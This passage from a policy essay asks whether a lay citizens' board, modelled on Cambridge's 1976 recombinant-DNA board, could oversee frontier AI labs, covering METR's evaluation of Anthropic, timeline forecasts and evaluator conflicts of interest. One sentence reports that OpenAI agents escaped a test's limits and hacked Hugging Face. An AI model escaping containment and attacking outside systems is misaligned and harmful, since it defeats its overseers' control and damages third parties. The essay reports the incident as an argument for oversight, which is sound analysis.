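A board could help with this problem by asking the company to define the threshold so that two outsiders with the same data would reach the same answer, and to name someone outside the company to apply it. It could also draw on existing criticism, as the Cambridge board did. METR (2026) had already found in May that the company's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

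Public standards are at an early stage. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside evaluators. The British government told Parliament that its AI Security Institute would publish details of new international technical standards before a G20 meeting in Miami. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted in September that no standards existed for this kind of evaluation. The board would therefore have a text to amend, but would have to write more of it than the Cambridge board did.

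### Whether the facts hold still

The hazard that the Cambridge board studied changed little between August and December 1976, whereas forecasts about AI changed several times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had barely changed. By November they thought AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance that progress would be as fast as METR's figures implied.

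Suppose a city had appointed a board on 6 August 2026 and asked for a report by 21 December, the same dates Cambridge followed fifty years earlier. The members would have started work just before Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was below two. By early December they would have had to consider METR's study, the new forecasts, the doubts about whether the company had crossed its own threshold, and the delay to its next training run. If METR is right about the rate, AI would have advanced as much during the board's four and a half months of study as it would have in about nine months at the earlier pace.

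This objection is serious if a board is asked for a single verdict on how dangerous AI is. It is less serious for rules about who must report what, because those do not go out of date when a model improves. A standing board could also set conditions that take effect when a particular event occurs instead of on a fixed date, as the 1977 ordinance did by requiring city approval for any experiment that NIH moved to a lower containment level.

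Anthropic's delay might give a board some time, as the moratorium did in Cambridge, but it covers only one company, and the facts before the board would keep changing if competitors carried on. OpenAI has also called for a slower pace, though without specifics, according to AI Forecast Ledger.

### Enforcement and harms beyond one city

Cambridge could fine a laboratory, close it and send an inspector to check its drains. Nobody has comparable power over frontier AI research. SE Gyges, a critic of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the company can take away any authority METR has. As the British MP's question shows, giving the US government the power to halt advanced AI development for safety reasons was still only a proposal in late November.

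The people near the laboratory would have been the most exposed to escaped bacteria, although the bacteria could also have spread beyond Cambridge, as Daniel Branton pointed out at the time. Their greater exposure gave the city a good claim to decide and made distance a real safeguard. With AI, the host city has no such claim and distance is not a safeguard. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts models and data, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Moving OpenAI's offices to an unpopulated area would not have protected Hugging Face, so Alfred Vellucci's best question in 1976, about a remote site, would not help a board judge AI risk.

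A city has less right to accept a risk from frontier AI than Cambridge had to accept one from recombinant DNA. The Cambridge board accepted a risk on behalf of its neighbours, who could vote out the council. A panel of San Franciscans that approved Anthropic's research would be accepting a risk for billions of people who had no say. The slogan at the first Cambridge hearing, "No recombination without representation", would be an argument against such a panel.

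A city could still set rules for work inside its borders, and Massachusetts's highest court accepted in the Arthur D. Little case that a community may refuse a danger that another might tolerate. A local refusal could protect residents from sarin, but if an AI company moved its researchers to the next town, residents would be just as exposed to its model as before.

A national legislature would be a better sponsor. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence, and Mowshowitz supports the idea. James Sullivan could not give the Cambridge board subpoena power. But even a national board would represent only one country, and Byrne's exchange with Anthropic shows how little a legislature can do when it can only make requests of a foreign company. For the largest risks, panels in several countries would need to work from the same evidence, and their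 governments would have to agree to act on what the panels found.

### Whether the subject is too technical

Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and much of it is formal analysis. METR's staff spent roughly 1,100 hours on the November study, assuming its two and a half full-time workers kept a 40-hour week. The Cambridge board's eight voting members spent a total of about 800 hours on testimony and deliberation. A lay board could put in nearly as much time as the specialists did, but it would get less done per hour.

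Several important points take little technical knowledge to understand. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A layperson can see why this does not mean the company's models improve 12 times faster. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still wait weeks for computing power, and it may fail.

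The choice of baseline is also easy to explain. Suppose a company's score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, so progress is 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier period was unusually slow and the normal pace was 14 points, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR said the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it offered other explanations for that result.

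The August report also disclosed that a filter meant to block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed. Who checks that a safeguard is working, and how often, is the kind of question the Cambridge board handled well.

METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and members would struggle to choose among them. The mock jurors who heard very complex testimony trusted the expert with the better credentials, and a lay board might do the same. Technical staff could explain what each assumption implies, but neither they nor METR could tell the board which one is right, because most of them fit the data about equally well.

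### Whether skilled advocates could capture the board

Anthropic and its critics both have persuasive speakers, and the newcomers at the Harvard talk on extinction risk show that an hour with one of them can change people's views considerably. A board could reduce the risk of being swayed by a speaker's skill if it questioned opposing witnesses together and returned to the same point later, as the Cambridge board did.

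Capture through jobs and friendships is harder to address because it affects the specialists the board would rely on. METR disclosed that one member of its Anthropic team had talked to the company about a job, received an offer and declined it. A colleague reviewed that person's work. METR has also written that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

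METR took no payment from Anthropic for the study, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It noted that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. That risk gives evaluators a reason to be lenient even if nobody pays them. METR disclosed the problem and criticised the redactions anyway, which is good evidence of honesty, but a public body should not have to depend on an evaluator's character.

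Government can have the same problem. Matt Clifford chairs a British public research agency and formerly advised the prime minister on AI. In September the chair of the Commons science committee complained that Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while keeping the agency post.

These ties make lay members more useful, since most residents have never worked in AI and do not hope to. The board's technical staff should also be as independent of the companies as possible, with public pay, disclosed interests and a ban on working for the companies for some years after they leave. Anthropic, which pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, has said that pooled or government funding for evaluators would be better than this arrangement. The board could also have two teams analyse the same data separately. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly said that repeatable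 tests matter as well as access.

### What a lay board could decide

| Question | Who could answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who should see the unredacted evidence, and who should pay the evaluators? | The board alone | It turns on trust and conflicts of interest. |
| What must a company report, to whom and how soon? | The board alone | Members can compare simple rules, and these help at any level of risk. |
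| Does the removed evidence support METR's conclusion? | The board with technical staff | Someone has to read it in confidence and explain it. |
| Is a 14-day wait long enough? | The board with technical staff | It depends on how long useful tests take. |
| Do the systems that watch AI agents work? | The board with technical staff | Specialists can attack the systems and show the board what got through. |
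| Will AI replace the best AI researchers in 2027? | Not a lay board | Specialists who know the field disagree, and no available test can settle it. |
| Should people in other countries bear the risk? | Not a board from one place | Its members do not represent them. |

A sensible board would probably say of the dispute between Lifland and Erdil that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, that nobody outside could check by how much, and that the board could not tell how long this would continue. It could still recommend prompt reports on new internal models, outside tests of monitoring, and confidential access to the missing evidence. These measures would be a small burden if Erdil is right, and useful but far too weak if Lifland and colleagues are.

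The hard decision is whether to pause. A long pause would do great harm if full automation is still many years away, since it would delay medicines and other benefits to prevent something that was not about to happen, but going ahead could be disastrous if full automation arrives in 2027. The Cambridge board could mostly avoid this kind of choice, because weakened bacteria and a P3 laboratory let the research continue while cutting the risk. Nobody has yet shown that precautions that burden research as little would contain a model that can improve its successors, so a board on AI might have to choose between the forecasts. Technical staff could explain what each forecast assumes, but the members would still have to decide which mistake they would rather risk.
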